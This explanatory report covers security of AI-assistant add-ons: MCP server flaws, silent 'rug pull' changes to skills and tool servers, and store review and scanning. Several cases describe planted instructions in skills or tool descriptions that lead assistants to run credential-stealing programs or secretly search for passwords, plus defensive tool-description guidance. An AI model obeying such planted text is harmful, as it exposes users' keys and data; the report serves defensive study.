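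The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the American signals intelligence agency, lists another recorded flaw, CVE-2025-49596. It affected MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers during development, and let an attacker run code on the developer's machine by sending crafted messages. Version 0.14.1 fixed it. The NSA includes the flaw among risks that people had "identified and/or exploited", but doesn't say whether anyone had exploited this one.

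Repairs take time and do not always work. Shi and colleagues found that fixed flaws took an average of 37.3 days from disclosure to repair, and unfixed ones had been public for an average of 92.3 days. The average repair changed about 200 lines of code. Of the 41 repairs they examined, four left the flaw exploitable.

One example is CVE-2025-5276 in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text. The server originally accepted any address, so a caller could make it fetch pages from inside its own network. The developer limited it to ordinary web addresses and blocked private ones, but a user pointed out that the new check could still miss some private addresses. It is hard to secure a server that has to visit arbitrary websites by blocking addresses, because the developer must anticipate every form a forbidden address can take.

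### The dispute over local servers

In MCP's local transport, called stdio, the assistant starts the server as a program on the user's machine and exchanges text with it directly. The assistant's settings contain the command that starts the program, so anyone who can change that command can choose what runs on the machine.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical design flaw in Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build MCP products. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX Security's researchers found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant that let developers configure their own local server. They then ran commands on six live commercial services. OX Security lists ten affected products, three of which had a patch when it published the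 list.

OX Security wanted Anthropic to change the SDKs to start only programs that were on an approved list or described in a fixed manifest. According to OX Security, Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". Anthropic reportedly considered the transport a secure default and left developers to check any input that reached the command.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the specification and SDKs explains that a malicious local server can already run any code because the user has started it. It adds that the transport "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges must enforce the separation themselves. The project's maintainers put it more bluntly in meeting notes from March 2026, quoted by the security company Cantina: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution."

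Both sides therefore agree about what the transport does. The policy's argument works well for a user who knowingly installs a program, but in OX Security's main cases an outsider supplies the command through a web form or a planted instruction. Cantina describes one such case in the coding assistant Cursor, where hostile text could get the model to add a new server to Cursor's settings, and Cursor would then start it. Cursor responded by preventing the model from editing those settings without approval.

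OX Security's estimate of scale is less convincing. The company cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but a download is dangerous in this way only if an outsider can influence the command. On a typical laptop, where only the owner edits the settings, the transport adds little to the ordinary risk of installing software. There is evidence of serious flaws in particular products and of a default that made those flaws easy to create.

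A list of approved commands in the SDKs would probably have prevented some of these flaws. It would also have restricted developers who need to start their own programs, which is what the transport is for. Such lists aren't reliable either, since one of the ten flaws OX Security reported was a way to bypass one. MCP's rules already require assistants that offer one-click installation to show the exact command, mark it as dangerous and ask for approval. This helps users who understand the command, but it doesn't protect a web service that accepts commands from strangers.

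### Safer defaults

Most of the proposals would make the safe setting the default. The NSA notes that authorisation is optional in MCP. Padilla traces the open servers to the protocol's history. Its designers first had local servers in mind, where the operating system decides who can connect, and remote access came later without equivalent protection. *Exposed by Design* recommends that SDKs turn on OAuth for every remote server, so that a developer has to switch it off deliberately. It also recommends that registries show whether a server requires a login.

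File access could have a similar default. Huang and colleagues point out that the official TypeScript SDK has no built-in function for keeping a file path inside a folder, so developers write their own, often incorrectly. Checks that could be bypassed accounted for 61.6% of the scan's findings and missing checks for 36.4%, so telling developers to validate their input is not enough. The researchers also propose that each tool list the folders it needs, so the assistant can show the list to the user and enforce it.

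In tests by Huang and colleagues, a sandbox stopped all 150 attacks without blocking normal requests. However, they counted only cases where the sandbox did both, so the result shows that confinement can work but doesn't measure how often it would interfere with legitimate tools.

Shi and colleagues found that only 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions they collected contained any security guidance. Their system, SpellSmith, is for users who cannot change a server's code. It adds guidance to each tool's description, such as which inputs are risky and which requests the model should refuse, and makes the model reconsider a tool call before sending it.

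The test of SpellSmith used 792 hostile prompts aimed at real flaws in 130 tools. The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded at least once.

| Guidance in the description | Without reconsideration | With reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| A general warning | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| A warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| A warning about the likely flaw | 9.09% | 0.13% |

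The lowest rate, 0.13%, represents a single prompt. Reconsideration accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the rate to 3.16% even without guidance. A warning about the wrong flaw worked nearly as well as a warning about the right one, which suggests that the model became more cautious in general. It might also refuse legitimate requests, but Shi and colleagues measured only how often attacks succeeded. They tested only GPT-4o, an older model, so the benefit could be smaller for newer models that already refuse more of these attacks.

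Security guidance in tool descriptions also makes poisoned descriptions harder for reviewers to spot, because it fills legitimate descriptions with commands to the model, which is what tool poisoning looks like. The guidance doesn't protect an open remote server either, because an attacker can call the tools directly without a model reading the warning.

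## Add-ons that change after they are approved

A store can review an add-on only as it exists at the time, and a user can approve only the permissions it requests at installation. The add-on may then run for years, during which its developer can usually change it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a system checks something once and keeps relying on the result after it is no longer true.

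A silent change alters what an add-on does, or where it sends data, without changing its name. Security researchers often call a hostile silent change a rug pull. Most silent changes are probably harmless, and many fix flaws, so software makers like to deliver updates automatically. A hostile update can arrive the same way.

### Where the change can happen

The most familiar change is a new version. The developer publishes new code or instructions, and the user's software installs them, often automatically. A store can review each version because the developer has to submit the files to it.

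A remote service, like the invoice add-on described earlier, can change without a new version. The store has no copy of the program on the developer's server, so it can't compare the current program with the one it approved.

A skill can also tell the assistant to read a web page, such as a set-up guide. Whoever controls that page can rewrite it after a reviewer has read it, without changing the skill.

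Sometimes a new person or company takes control of an add-on after approval. When a developer sells a project, the buyer gets its code, its users and the access those users granted to the previous owner. An attacker who hijacks a publisher's account gets much the same. The new controller still has to publish a version, alter a server or rewrite a page to do any harm, but users receive the change under a name they already trust.

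### Precedents from smart speakers and browsers

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, runs outside developers' voice apps, called skills. In January 2020, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues collected 90,194 different skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries for *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*. Each skill had a list of phrases it responded to, called the interaction model, and a program on a server that composed its replies, called the back end. Amazon certified a skill again if its developer changed the interaction model, but not if the developer changed only the back end.

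The researchers demonstrated the gap with a skill of their own. After Amazon approved it, they could change the back end so that the skill asked people for sensitive information it had never requested during certification. The study collected 90,194 skills but didn't measure how many had changed after approval. Amazon told Threatpost (2021) that it also monitored live skills and quickly deactivated any that broke its rules. Monitoring is a sensible response to back-end changes, but Amazon gave no figures on how well it worked.

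A remote tool server has the same two parts as an Alexa skill, but the boundary between them is weaker. Alexa sent a skill only requests that matched its approved interaction model, and a person heard the reply. A tool server can change its list of tools after the user connects it, and its replies go to a model that may be able to use the user's mail and files.

Browser extensions usually update themselves, which makes a publisher's store account valuable to attackers. On 24 December 2024, an employee of the data-security company Cyberhaven clicked a link in a phishing email about the company's Chrome extension. The link led to Google's genuine consent page, where the employee authorised a malicious application. According to Cyberhaven (2024), the employee had multi-factor authentication switched on but received no prompt, and the attacker never obtained the employee's Google password. The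 application's permissions let the attacker upload a new version of the extension, which Google's store review approved.

The malicious version of Cyberhaven's Chrome extension was active for about 25 hours, from 1:32 UTC on 25 December to 2:50 the next morning. Ting (2024) reports in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* that it affected only the Chrome-based browsers that updated automatically in that period. Its code mainly looked for Facebook advertising accounts. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) adds that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users in total, that the same campaign may have compromised.

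An add-on's own publisher can make a harmful change, as happened with Urban VPN Proxy. The free Chrome extension had more than 6 million users, a 4.7-star rating and a "Featured" badge from Google. Koi found that version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025, began copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI assistants. It did so whether or not the VPN was connected, and users could stop it only by removing the extension. Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the same publisher in the Chrome and Edge stores, including an ad blocker.

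The publisher had partly disclosed the collection. A new set-up prompt mentioned "ChatAI communication" and presented the monitoring as protection, and the privacy policy said that the company shared AI prompts for marketing analytics. But anyone who had installed the extension before July received the new code without seeing that set-up prompt.

Urban VPN's operator is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker. BiScience also offers other extension developers a ready-made component for collecting and selling their users' data, so a developer can give a buyer access to users without selling the extension. A store that checked only for changes of ownership would miss this.

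### Assistant add-ons since September 2025

Koi called postmark-mcp the first malicious tool server found in real use. The package let an assistant send email through a commercial service, Postmark. Its developer had copied Postmark's own open-source server and published it under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Postmark had not put its server on npm and had no connection with the package.

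The first 15 releases of the mail tool worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to an address the developer controlled. The tool still reported success to the assistant each time, so even a model that resisted every planted instruction would have kept using it.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded this package on 15 September, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, appeared on 26 September. The 15 clean releases and the discovery therefore all fit into eleven days, so Koi's description of a tool that could be legitimate "for months" doesn't fit this package. A developer can produce a long version history in an afternoon, even though it can look like a long record of good behaviour.

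Koi estimated that the server exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that these represented 300 organisations, and that each accounted for 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi called this a "guestimate", and the step from downloads to organisations is probably the weakest.

The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but copies already installed could keep forwarding mail until users removed them.

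In June 2026, the security company AIR showed how a skill's behaviour could change while its files did not. The Hacker News (2026) describes a test skill presented as a way to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill directed the assistant to follow set-up instructions on a website AIR controlled. At first, the address led to Google's genuine documentation, and the skill passed every scanner AIR tried.

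AIR got the skill into a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks, and advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers. After people installed the skill, AIR replaced the page it linked to with instructions to download and run a script. The script was harmless by design and only sent AIR the user's email address. AIR counted about 26,000 assistants this way. Nobody else has confirmed the number, and AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills at the time.

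The method is easier to verify than the number. The scanners examined the files AIR submitted, and those files never changed. The money-radar skill on ClawHub worked similarly, fetching its product list from the publisher's website before each answer. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's documentation already warns about skills that fetch outside pages, because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

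A criminal campaign the following month changed the skills themselves. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to an account that copied the code and skills of an AI tool called Paperclip and published them under a nearly identical name. The copies appeared on skills.sh, a public registry run by the hosting company Vercel, on 5 July 2026. On 11 July, the attacker added a set-up document with instructions for assistants to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys. Vercel and GitHub removed the copies on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

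The main file of each skill still described legitimate work. The harmful command was in a secondary document that the assistant was supposed to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills referred the assistant to another skill that contained the document, so a reviewer who opened only one of these skills could find nothing wrong with it.

TechRadar reported 1.7 million downloads for this family of skills. Probably few of those downloads came before 11 July, because on that day the trending list on skills.sh showed 46,600 for six of the copies. Zenity doesn't know how many different people the total represents, because it combines separate counters for related skills.

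The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. People there spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, while the malicious skills stayed up for 22 days. The comparison isn't exact, because PyPI packages contain code that existing malware checks can examine, whereas the skills contained a command inside a page of instructions. But it suggests that skill registries lack some of the defenses older registries have built up.

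Fogel (2026), in *Deadbugz*, describes a tool server that changed the text it sent to the assistant while people were using it. The server formatted and summarised text as advertised, but after a few ordinary requests it began to return tool descriptions and prompts that told the assistant to look for passwords and keys on the user's computer without mentioning it. The hostile text had been in the server's code from the beginning, but a short test would have shown only the harmless version.

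An account on GitHub tried to spread the server on 10 August by proposing changes to 23 projects belonging to other people in 74 minutes. Most of the proposals would have added the server to a project's settings. When Fogel checked on behalf of the security company Pillar, 19 were closed, four were open and none had been merged. Deadbugz is therefore good evidence that someone tried this attack in public, but not evidence that it reached anyone.

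Most of the large numbers in these cases come from companies that sell protection, or from counters that measure something other than victims.

| Case | Published figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Urban VPN and related listings | Over 8 million users | Store counters, added up by Koi |
| Cyberhaven's attackers | Over 2.6 million users of extensions that may have been compromised | An estimate by a consultancy working for Cyberhaven |
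| postmark-mcp | 1,643 downloads in total | A download count reported by The Hacker News |
| postmark-mcp | 300 organisations; 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day | A rough estimate by Koi |
| AIR's test skill | About 26,000 assistants | AIR's own count |
| Copied Paperclip skills | Over 1.7 million installs | Registry counters, added up by Zenity Labs |

Zenity (2026) reports another malicious skill that passed 250,000 installs and went unnoticed for several months. That figure comes from a press release for the company's skill-testing service. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes this commercial interest but still finds Zenity's central argument hard to dispute.

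### How often tool servers change

The best evidence on how common such changes are among tool servers comes from Kraishan, who copied the whole public MCP registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest only eleven months old. For 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's description, software packages and internet addresses with those of the next version.

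Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of these. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the server kept its identifiers while its description or destination changed. And 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registry name but moved their remote address to a different host.

The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Every rewritten description counts as silent, even if the developer only corrected a spelling mistake, and 36.4% of the servers had a rewritten description. The registry description is also separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads.

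A move to another host matters more, because requests that used to go to one computer may now go to another, perhaps with the user's data in them. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine, and a developer who changes hosting company has to make such a move. But the registry can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify people who have already installed the server.

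Among the servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan takes this to mean that a typical review at installation was out of date the same day. That goes a little too far, since many developers probably noticed a mistake right after publishing and fixed it before anyone else had installed the server. But the median gap between one changed version and the next was only one day, so at least some servers kept changing after people could have started using them.

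The census probably misses the most important changes. The registry doesn't store tool definitions (the names, descriptions and schemas the model reads). None of the 72,606 records would reveal a server that behaved like Deadbugz, or one whose code changed behind a fixed address, as in the Alexa study.

Kraishan also scanned code for security weaknesses. The code was available for 14,353 servers, about two-thirds of the registry, and 15.2% of them had at least one finding. To learn how many findings were real, Kraishan checked 294 by hand, 42 for each of seven types of weakness. The share that turned out to be correct is the scanner's precision, and Kraishan multiplied each observed rate by it:

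corrected rate = observed rate × precision

The most common finding was unauthenticated exposure, in which a server's code appears to let outsiders connect without proving who they are. The scanner reported it in 1,373 servers, or 9.57%. Of the 42 findings that Kraishan checked, 30 were correct, or about 71%. Adjusting for that precision lowers the rate to about 6.8%, or roughly 980 servers.

| Weakness | Observed | Precision | Corrected |
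|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Token passthrough | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |

The correction matters most for command injection, where five out of six alarms were false. Command injection looks more common than token passthrough before the correction, but only a third as common after it. With only 42 checks for each type, the results are fairly rough, and the true rate of unauthenticated exposure could plausibly be anywhere from 5.4% to 7.9%. Kraishan made all the judgments alone and counted undecidable cases as false alarms. The correction does not account for weaknesses the scanner missed.

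The 0.71 correction applies only to the code scan, not to the 51.1%, 40.6% and 4.2% figures, which come from comparing registry records directly.

In Kraishan's census, servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan suggests that both may reflect careless development. Code size could also explain some of the link, because larger projects had more findings and may change more often. The comparison did not adjust for size.

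GitHub stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings. Kraishan found that, among servers of similar size and age, more stars were associated with somewhat lower odds of a serious finding, but most users can't make that comparison when they choose a server. AIR's skill inherited its stars from the collection it joined.

### What each remedy would have caught

The simplest remedy is pinning, which means the user's software keeps running the approved release of an add-on until someone chooses to update it. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to one of its first 15 releases would never have received the line of code that copied email.

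However, a publisher may be able to change the files behind a version number without changing the number. A content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files themselves, can reveal such a change because in practice any alteration produces a different hash. If an assistant had stored a hash of every file in the copied Paperclip skills on 5 July, it could have detected the new set-up document on 11 July. Hashing only the main file might not have revealed it.

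Neither method can stop a program on someone else's computer from changing. For remote tool servers, the assistant or the registry can keep a versioned copy of the tool definitions and compare it with what the server now sends. Fogel recommends storing a fingerprint of the definitions when the user approves the server. Such a fingerprint would have exposed the change in the Deadbugz descriptions. It would also have to cover the server's prompts, which carried hostile text too.

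The table shows whether each method would have protected or warned someone who had approved the add-on while it still looked harmless.

| Case | Fixed version | Content hash of installed files | Versioned tool definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban VPN | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberhaven | Yes | Yes | No |
| postmark-mcp | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Copied Paperclip skills | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIR's test skill | No | Only if it covered the linked page | No |
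| Deadbugz, remote server | No | No | Yes |
| Alexa back end | No | No | No |

All of these methods detect change, so they depend on the first version having been safe. Someone who first installed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious version, and its hash would have matched every day. A publisher's signature has a similar limit, because the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious release as easily as the clean ones.

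Add-ons can also contain parts that change separately. The 2.75% of servers with a dependency that lacks a fixed version may pull in new outside code even when the user has fixed the server's own version. For a skill like AIR's, it is safest to copy the linked instructions into the skill, so that one hash covers both. Storing a hash of the linked web page would also work, but ordinary pages change so often that most warnings would be false alarms.

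No method in the table would have detected a change to an Alexa back end. An outsider can only watch what such a service does or limit what it can reach.

Renewed consent requires the user to approve an add-on again after it changes. It works only if something detects the change, so it relies on hashes and versioned definitions. Kraishan proposes that registries store tool definitions, publish the differences between versions and require new consent when a server moves to another host. Fogel wants renewed approval before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions. ChatGPT, by contrast, has a setting that automatically enables new read actions without asking the user again.

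Asking users to approve an add-on again after every change would probably produce too many prompts. Kraishan's comparison recorded 16,627 changes across 8,900 servers in at most eleven months, or about 1.9 per server. At that rate, someone with 20 servers would see about 37 prompts if each change produced one. There were only 441 moves to another host, so the same person would see about one prompt if only moves produced them. A few servers that change constantly raise the average of 1.9, and changes made together could share a prompt, but prompting only for moves would still interrupt people far less.

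A prompt also has to describe the change honestly. If Urban VPN had shown its new set-up prompt to existing users, they would have read that the extension processed their AI conversations to protect them. Phone users refused permission requests about half as often when the developer supplied an explanation, so many of Urban VPN's users would probably have agreed. A more useful prompt would show what changed in terms the publisher can't choose, such as a new destination for data or a new kind of access.

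### The cost of waiting

Pinning an add-on to one version also keeps that version's flaws. Someone who had kept Anthropic's Git server at an early release to avoid a rug pull would have missed the two fixes described earlier. Fixes for tool servers are already slow to arrive, and each day a user waits to install one gives attackers more time to exploit a publicly known flaw.

In the Cyberhaven case, automatic updates delivered both the malicious version, 24.10.4, and its replacement, 24.10.5. A browser that stayed on an older version would have been safe, but one that stopped updating after it received 24.10.4 would have kept the malicious code. Cyberhaven's planned remedies include releasing new versions gradually and letting customers control when they receive them.

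One compromise is to wait a few days before installing a new release, in the hope that someone else finds any problems first. The cases give a rough idea of how long that would take.

| Harmful release or change | Time until discovery or removal |
|---|---|
| Two PyPI packages from the Paperclip attacker | Under two hours and under one hour |
| Cyberhaven 24.10.4 | About 25 hours |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | At most 11 days |
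| Copied Paperclip skills | 22 days |
| Urban VPN 5.5.0 | Months |

A one-week wait would have avoided the PyPI packages and the Cyberhaven release, but not the copied skills or Urban VPN. It might have worked for postmark-mcp, depending on when in those eleven days the bad version appeared. The list contains only detected attacks, so it probably makes waiting look more effective than it is. Waiting also works only if someone examines the release in the meantime. If every user and scanner waited a week, they would find the problem a week later.

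Security fixes could skip the waiting period, but the assistant would need a way to recognise them. It can't rely on the publisher's label, because an attacker who has hijacked the account can call a malicious release an urgent fix. An independent record, such as the flaw's CVE entry, is safer. The entry often lists the version that fixes the flaw, and the assistant could install that version at once while holding back other updates. Maintainers of small projects may fix a flaw without requesting a CVE entry, and their users would still have to wait.

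Users of a remote service cannot delay its updates. The developer can fix a flaw for everyone within minutes, and can introduce a hostile change just as quickly.

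## Store review and automated scanning

Many stores review add-ons before listing them, and some keep checking them afterwards. Google, Apple and Amazon have reviewed outside software on a large scale for years, with fairly consistent results. Their reviews quickly stop a lot of crude malware but miss a small number of harmful products, a few of which reach millions of people.

### From submission to verdict

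A review starts when a publisher uploads files or, for a remote tool server, submits the server's address. A large store receives more submissions than its staff could read, so software scans everything first and people review only a selection.

Static checks search the files without running them. They look for commands that start other programs, passwords left in the text, downloads from unfamiliar sites and similar warning signs. They take seconds, but they can't establish why a command is there, because a legitimate installer and malware may both download and run a program.

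Antivirus engines compare files with known malware and check web addresses against lists of malicious ones. They work best when someone has already seen the same file or a similar one.

In test execution, the store runs the add-on in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. This can expose behaviour disguised in the code, but only if it occurs during the test.

A publisher's reputation is evidence from outside the files. Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025), in *It's not Easy*, found that publishers of malicious Chrome extensions had an average of about 338 extensions each (median 18), while publishers with only harmless extensions averaged 2.7 (median 1). A store therefore has good reason to examine a known offender's next submission closely. Reputation is no help with a brand-new account, though, and the attackers who used Cyberhaven's account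 benefited from the company's good name.

A language model can read an add-on's instructions and compare them with its stated purpose. This matters most for skills, where an attack may consist of ordinary sentences that a pattern search would miss. But an attacker can write the instructions to influence the model's verdict, as in any other prompt injection.

Human reviewers handle cases that software can't settle, such as whether a weather tool has any reason to read saved passwords, but they are slow and sometimes disagree.

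Most of the automated stages give each submission a score. If the score is above a threshold set by the store, the store rejects the submission or sends it to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless add-ons.

### Google's WebEval

*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes WebEval, the system Google built to find malicious extensions in the Chrome Web Store. WebEval examined each extension's code, ran the extension to observe its behaviour, and used a machine-learning model to classify the results. According to *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024), Google had to retrain that model every day to account for newly reviewed extensions.

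Few stores have published results as good as Google's. In three years, Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all submissions. Its WebEval system had a detection rate of 96.5%, and Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation.

Even so, fewer than 100 extensions escaped immediate detection and infected more than 50 million Chrome users, an average of at least 500,000 users per extension. At most about one extension escaped in this way for every hundred malicious ones that Google detected.

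A detection rate counts every malicious extension equally, however many users it has. Suppose two scanners each catch 97 out of 100 malicious extensions. If the three that the first scanner misses have 50 users each, and the three that the second misses have a million each, the first leaves 150 people exposed and the second leaves three million. A store that wants to know how well it protects people should therefore weight each miss by its installs and publish that figure alongside the unweighted rate.

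The same reasoning suggests focusing human review on the most widely installed extensions. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, found that only 1.4% of Chrome extensions had more than 100,000 users. In a store of about 124,000 extensions, that is roughly 1,700, few enough for people to examine closely and re-examine as they grow. Installs are a much better measure of harm than the number of listings, though still an imperfect one, since a skill that empties cryptocurrency wallets can do more damage to 200 people than an advertising extension does to 20,000.

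Google's 96.5% detection rate, like every such figure, also covers only malware that someone eventually identified. An extension that nobody ever recognised as malicious would not count as a miss.

### The Chrome Web Store since WebEval

Two studies from 2024 reflect much less well on Google's review. Hsu and colleagues examined records of 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for containing malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. One extension stayed in the store for eight and a half years after its last update.

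Those extensions had about 280 million users in total, with people counted once for each malicious extension they had. The typical malicious extension had few users, but a quarter had more than 5,000.

Moreno and colleagues collected 366,617 extensions over four years, along with the labels Google attaches to those it removes. Extensions labelled as malware had a median lifetime of 282 days, compared with the 25 minutes that Google reported in 2015. Both 2024 studies relied on programs that visited the store once a day, so they would usually have missed an extension that Google removed within the hour. Their figures therefore describe malware that got past the first checks, while the 2015 figure also includes malware that those checks caught. Google may also have become slower, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

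The stronger criticism is that Google seems not to use its past removals to find similar extensions. Moreno and colleagues found 17,021 extensions still in the store that probably broke its rules, and 86% of them were identical or extremely similar to ones Google had already removed. Many of the rule-breaking extensions they studied were repetitive wallpaper pages or advertising rather than malware, and similarity alone doesn't prove a violation. But Hsu and colleagues describe three screenshot tools with identical code that broke the store's policies, which Google removed one at a time in January, February and March 2023.

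User reviews, which Felt and colleagues had hoped would protect phone users, did not make up for what store checks missed. About half of the malicious extensions in the Chrome store had no ratings. The rest had a median rating of 4.997 out of 5, almost the same as harmless extensions.

Rosenzweig and colleagues tried to build a better detector by training three machine-learning classifiers on 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malware and tens of thousands that they assumed were harmless. The best classifier was 98% accurate on extensions outside its training data. They then ran all three on 35,462 extensions that developers had published or updated in 2023.

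The classifiers agreed that 1,131 of these were malicious. Google had already removed 28 of them before the researchers began checking. The researchers reviewed another 200 by hand and confirmed that 40 were malicious. Those 40 had 11 million users in total. Most of the alarms were probably false, but the sample was not random, so the one-in-five rate is only a rough guide to the rest.

Part of the explanation is that malware changes. When Rosenzweig and colleagues trained their best classifier without any malicious extensions from 2023, it missed 3.8% of the older malware but 66.2% of the malware from 2023. A high score on last year's attacks is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will catch this year's, which is presumably why Google retrained WebEval daily.

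### Phones and voice assistants

In February 2012, Google announced Bouncer, a system that ran each Android app on a simulated phone and looked for signs of malware. Google reported that downloads of potentially malicious apps had fallen by 40% between the first and second halves of 2011, while Bouncer was in use. Within months of the announcement, the security researchers Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller showed that an app could detect when Bouncer was testing it, which would let a malicious app hide its behavior until the test was over.

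Apple's App Store had its best-known failure in September 2015. Someone had distributed an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, and developers in China had used it without knowing that it added malicious code to their apps. The infected apps, which included a version of the messaging service WeChat, passed Apple's review. According to internal emails that emerged in a 2021 court case, 128 million users were affected. The malware, which researchers named XcodeGhost, got through partly because the developers were honest, had good reputations and made apps that did what they advertised.

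In its most recent annual figures, Google reported that in 2025 it stopped more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps from reaching Google Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. The figures for 2024 were 2.36 million and 158,000. The fall could mean that fewer people tried to publish such apps or that Google caught a smaller share of them. It is impossible to tell which from these totals without an estimate of how many got through.

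To test store review, researchers led by Long Cheng at Clemson University wrote and submitted 234 simple Alexa skills that deliberately broke Amazon's rules. Amazon eventually approved all 234, they reported in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020). Google rejected more than half of the rule-breaking apps they submitted for its voice assistant.

This is a harsh test because the researchers could revise a rejected skill and resubmit it, but a real attacker can do the same. It is also much more informative than a count of blocked apps, since the researchers knew exactly how many bad skills they had submitted.

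### Three scanners on ClawHub

ClawHub, the store that suffered the malware outbreak of early 2026, now runs several scanners on its skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the latest public versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May. Some of the researchers work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and others for the chip company NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

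| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and web addresses, using about 70 outside security services | 5,225 (7.7%) |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in the code and text | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | The instructions and the abilities the skill claims, partly with a language model | 32,856 (48.7%) |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the store. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and all three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the store. Koc and colleagues conclude that a store should not let any single scanner decide what to block.

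This is sound advice, but the overlap figures overstate how much the scanners disagree. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills, while the other two flagged fewer than 8% each, so most of SkillSpector's flags could not have been matched by another scanner. It accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged. SkillSpector also flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis had flagged, well above its overall rate. The scanners agree only somewhat more often than chance would predict.

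The scanners disagree mainly because they look for different things. An antivirus engine can recognise a password stealer packed inside a skill, but it is little help with a skill that openly asks for far more access than it needs, which SkillSpector is designed to detect. One skill on ClawHub copies the user's meeting notes to local files, using the login from a program already on the computer. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawHub rated it clean because the skill described exactly what it did. SkillSpector's warning was useful to anyone deciding whether to install the skill, but it wasn't evidence of an attack.

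ClawHub combines the scanner results with information about the skill's origin and gives each skill an overall verdict.

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

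A language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced the verdicts after reading the scanners' results. The verdicts are therefore not an independent record of which skills are malicious, and the bottom row does not establish that VirusTotal is more accurate than SkillSpector. If the model's verdicts tend to follow VirusTotal's results on malware, VirusTotal will look accurate whether or not it is. Koc and colleagues call the verdicts a "silver standard" and ask other researchers not to treat them as fact. They plan to have people label a sample of the disputed skills.

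The word "malicious" also covers more than malware here. ClawHub applied it to a browser-automation skill that advertised ways around websites' bot defences. That skill may not harm its own user, but a store can reasonably refuse to distribute it.

Google's labels for Chrome extensions have similar problems, even though Google's own reviewers back them. Moreno and colleagues found that Google had labelled nearly identical extensions differently, as malware, a policy violation or a minor policy violation. They also examined 90 popular extensions that Google had labelled malware but VirusTotal had never received, and found no clear reason for the label for 29 of them.

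VirusTotal's own results depend heavily on the kind of add-on, as a comparison with the earlier tests by Guo and colleagues shows.

| Add-ons considered malicious | Share VirusTotal flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7,140 Chrome extensions that Google removed as malware | 4.1% | Rosenzweig and colleagues |
| 206 skills with ClawHub's "malicious" verdict | 72.8% | Koc and colleagues |
| Real skills that delivered conventional malware | 99.3% | Guo and colleagues |
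| Real skills that stole credentials directly | 9.1% | Guo and colleagues |

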